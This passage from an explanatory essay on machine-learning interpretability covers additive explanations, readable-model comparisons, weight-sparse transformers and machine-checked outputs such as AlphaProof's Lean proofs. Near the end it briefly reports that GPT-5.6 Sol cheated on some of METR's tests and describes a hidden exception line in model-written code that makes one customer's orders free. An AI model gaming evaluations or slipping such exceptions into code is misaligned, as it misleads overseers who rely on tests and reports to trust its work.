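The average squared difference is 56.25 and the variance of the bank's scores is 718.75, so the measure is 0.92. The missing 8% is an *interaction*, the extra 30 points that an applicant gets for having both advantages together. A readable model can include this interaction as a separate term, as the second pneumonia model did with its pairs, and it then matches the bank's scores exactly:

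$$\text{score} = 20 + 30I + 10C + 30IC$$

where $I$ is 1 for a high income, $C$ is 1 for a clean record, and both are otherwise 0.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that when a company keeps an opaque model and explains it with one curve for each variable, the best such explanation leaves out exactly as much as an additive model would, provided the variables are independent. Any accuracy the opaque model gains over the best additive model comes from interactions between the variables, which are missing from the explanation the customer receives.

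The measure is no longer an upper limit for real data, where variables such as income and age tend to be correlated. On 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that explanations from other methods, including SHAP and LIME, reproduced the model better than this limit in 48% of cases.

### Choosing among readable models

A developer who wants a readable model has many to choose from. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared such models on 216 real datasets, 137 that required predicting a number and 79 that required a yes-or-no answer. It tested nine methods on the first kind and seven on the second. Four of these were tested on both, so the total of sixteen includes only twelve different methods. The comparison took more than 700,000 training runs.

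Two methods were usually best at predicting numbers: the *explainable boosting machine*, a descendant of Caruana's sum of curves, and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Billa and colleagues could also use a dataset's properties to predict fairly well which method would do better on it. For yes-or-no answers, no method was consistently best and the dataset's properties were little help in choosing one, so a developer has to try several.

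All twelve methods count as interpretable, so the ranking does not show how well the best of them would perform against a neural network. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that it left out most other kinds of interpretable model.

Billa and colleagues did find that methods which search hard for a small model, such as the shortest accurate decision tree, took much longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". An extra night of computing would matter little for a model that a hospital trains once a year, but longer training could matter more for an online shop that retrains hundreds of models every day.

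### Whether people understand readable models

People may still fail to understand a model that is called interpretable because of its form. Rudin cites the finding that a person can keep only seven items in mind, give or take two. Each of the 46 curves in the pneumonia model is easy to read, but a doctor can't keep them all in mind while thinking about a patient. Billa and colleagues avoided the problem by using features of the models, such as tree size, in place of human judgement.

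In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood opaque and interpretable models, using two real public policy problems. Participants tried to predict a model's output and identify its most important variable, and said how well they thought they understood it. The opaque models were about as understandable as the interpretable ones. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models may be harder to understand than their designers assume, and that extra information about a model can confuse people.

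These results are a good reason to test explanations on the people who will use them, but they don't show that the two kinds of model are equally safe. Someone who can predict a model's typical outputs may still miss a bad rule. A doctor could have predicted the pneumonia network's answers for most patients without suspecting what it did with asthma. With a readable model, only one well-informed person needs to find the bad rule, even if most users never look.

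### Why pictures and text are different

Rudin's argument starts from data whose columns are meaningful, but the pixels of a photograph have little meaning on their own. The brightness of the pixel in row 200 and column 310 is almost no help in telling whether the photograph shows a cat, and moving the camera slightly changes that pixel's value.

A model that only adds up the separate effects of its inputs can fail to detect even a simple visual property. An edge between two neighbouring pixels, for example, exists if one is dark and the other is light.

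| Left pixel | Right pixel | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | 0 |
| Dark | Light | 1 |
| Light | Dark | 1 |
| Light | Light | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, there is an edge half the time whether the left pixel is dark or light, and the same is true of the right pixel. Neither pixel has any effect on its own, so the best additive model always predicts 0.5 and the measure is 0, compared with 0.92 for the loan scores. A term for the pair would fix this, but even a small photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, too many terms for the model to remain readable, and a cat's ear involves far more than two pixels at a time.

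Text has the same difficulty. The word "good" can count for a film in one review and against it in another, as in "good actors, wasted", depending on the rest of the sentence. Most of what people now use language models for is work of this kind, and no short list of rules or sum of curves does it nearly as well.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but argues that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One approach is to make the network compare parts of a new image with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a cardinal because its head resembles the head in one photograph and its wing resembles the wing in another. The user can look at the photographs and disagree. But a network still measures the resemblance, so the user can't see whether it matched the heads by their shape or by the green leaves behind them.

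### Setting most of the weights to zero

OpenAI has tried to make language models easier to interpret by training them with most of their weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, the training program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has very few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many units.

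To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the units in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

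One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single mark. When the quoted text has to end, the model's attention finds the earlier token that activated the first unit and copies the second unit's number. The sign of that number determines which mark the model writes.

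Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by the average number of opening brackets per token. If the threshold were 0.15, for example, the circuit would output two brackets whenever the average was above that.

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correctly |
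| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correctly |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, wrongly |

After working out this method, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would fool the model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. People can rarely predict a neural network's faults from its method. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the three that the team worked out by hand had looked simple.

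Whether smaller circuits come with worse performance depends on what is held fixed. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero shrinks the model's circuits but makes it worse at predicting code, which is the trade-off Breiman would have expected. But enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, so that those weights can go in more places, both improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost ability by using a bigger model.

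The computation needed to train sparse models rises quickly, though, because training still calculates a slope for every weight, including those it then sets back to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with 10 million non-zero weights needs slopes for 10 billion weights. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep their models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Ergo uses about 55 billion weights for each token. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

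Later work supports the claim that sparsity itself makes models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time and found that a substantial proportion of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an explanation that held up on its own, a far higher proportion than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models as readable stand-ins for ordinary ones. They add small components that translate between the layers of the two models, so that a calculation can start in one and continue in the other. The results so far are preliminary, but if the method works for large models, developers could keep using the capable model and study its stand-in. They would then have to show that the stand-in makes the same mistakes for the same reasons.

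### Checking what an opaque system produces

Some tasks allow people to use an opaque system without having to trust it. The system does the difficult part once and produces something that people can check, and they then use the product without the system. A small example from algebra shows why this can work. Multiplying two complex numbers, $a + bi$ and $c + di$, normally takes four multiplications of ordinary numbers ($ac$, $bd$, $ad$ and $bc$). The following method takes three:

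$$k_1 = c(a+b), \qquad k_2 = a(d-c), \qquad k_3 = b(c+d)$$

The real part of the answer is $k_1 - k_3$ and the imaginary part is $k_1 + k_2$. Multiplying out the brackets gives $ac - bd$ and $ad + bc$, which are the correct values. This check takes a minute, and it is equally valid whether the method came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, looks for products of this kind. Language models propose changes to a program, an ordinary program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. People can confirm that the new method works by multiplying out brackets, although there are many more of them.

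AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. DeepMind chose this rule over a neural network trained for the same purpose. The rule performed better, and engineers could read it, correct it and predict what it would do, although it took an opaque system to find it.

A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee than a readable program. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a conventional program can check every step. The check doesn't depend on how AlphaProof found a step. The checker accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones, so even a system designed to deceive people couldn't get a false statement past it unless the checker had a fault.

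People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Lean's ordinary subtraction for non-negative whole numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A reader who didn't know this could accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one she had in mind. The proofs about the seL4 kernel depend on its specification in the same way.

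Programs are harder to check than proofs when nobody has written a complete specification. An engineer can read a scheduling rule of a few lines and see everything it does. If a language model writes 30,000 lines, she will probably rely on tests, and one line among them might say this:

```python
if customer_id == 48213:
    return 0
```

The line makes every order free for one customer, and a test will reveal this only if it happens to use that customer's number. A person who reads the line will notice the exception, but could not be expected to notice the same exception in a network's weights.

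Checking a system's output also reveals very little about the system itself. A correct proof doesn't show how the system found it, whether the system will solve the next problem, or how it would behave if a company let it handle payments. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could write working software but also cheated on some of METR's tests. A company that only runs the finished code can ignore some of these questions, but not if it lets the model act on its own, because each action then takes effect before anyone has checked it.

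A learned system can sometimes write a simple set of rules that people can check and use in its place. A language model could write a points system for pneumonia patients, for example, and a doctor could remove the line about asthma before the hospital used it. Many tasks have no known set of rules like this. Nobody has found a points system that can read a chest X-ray, so a hospital that wants a computer to read X-rays has to run the network itself on every patient.
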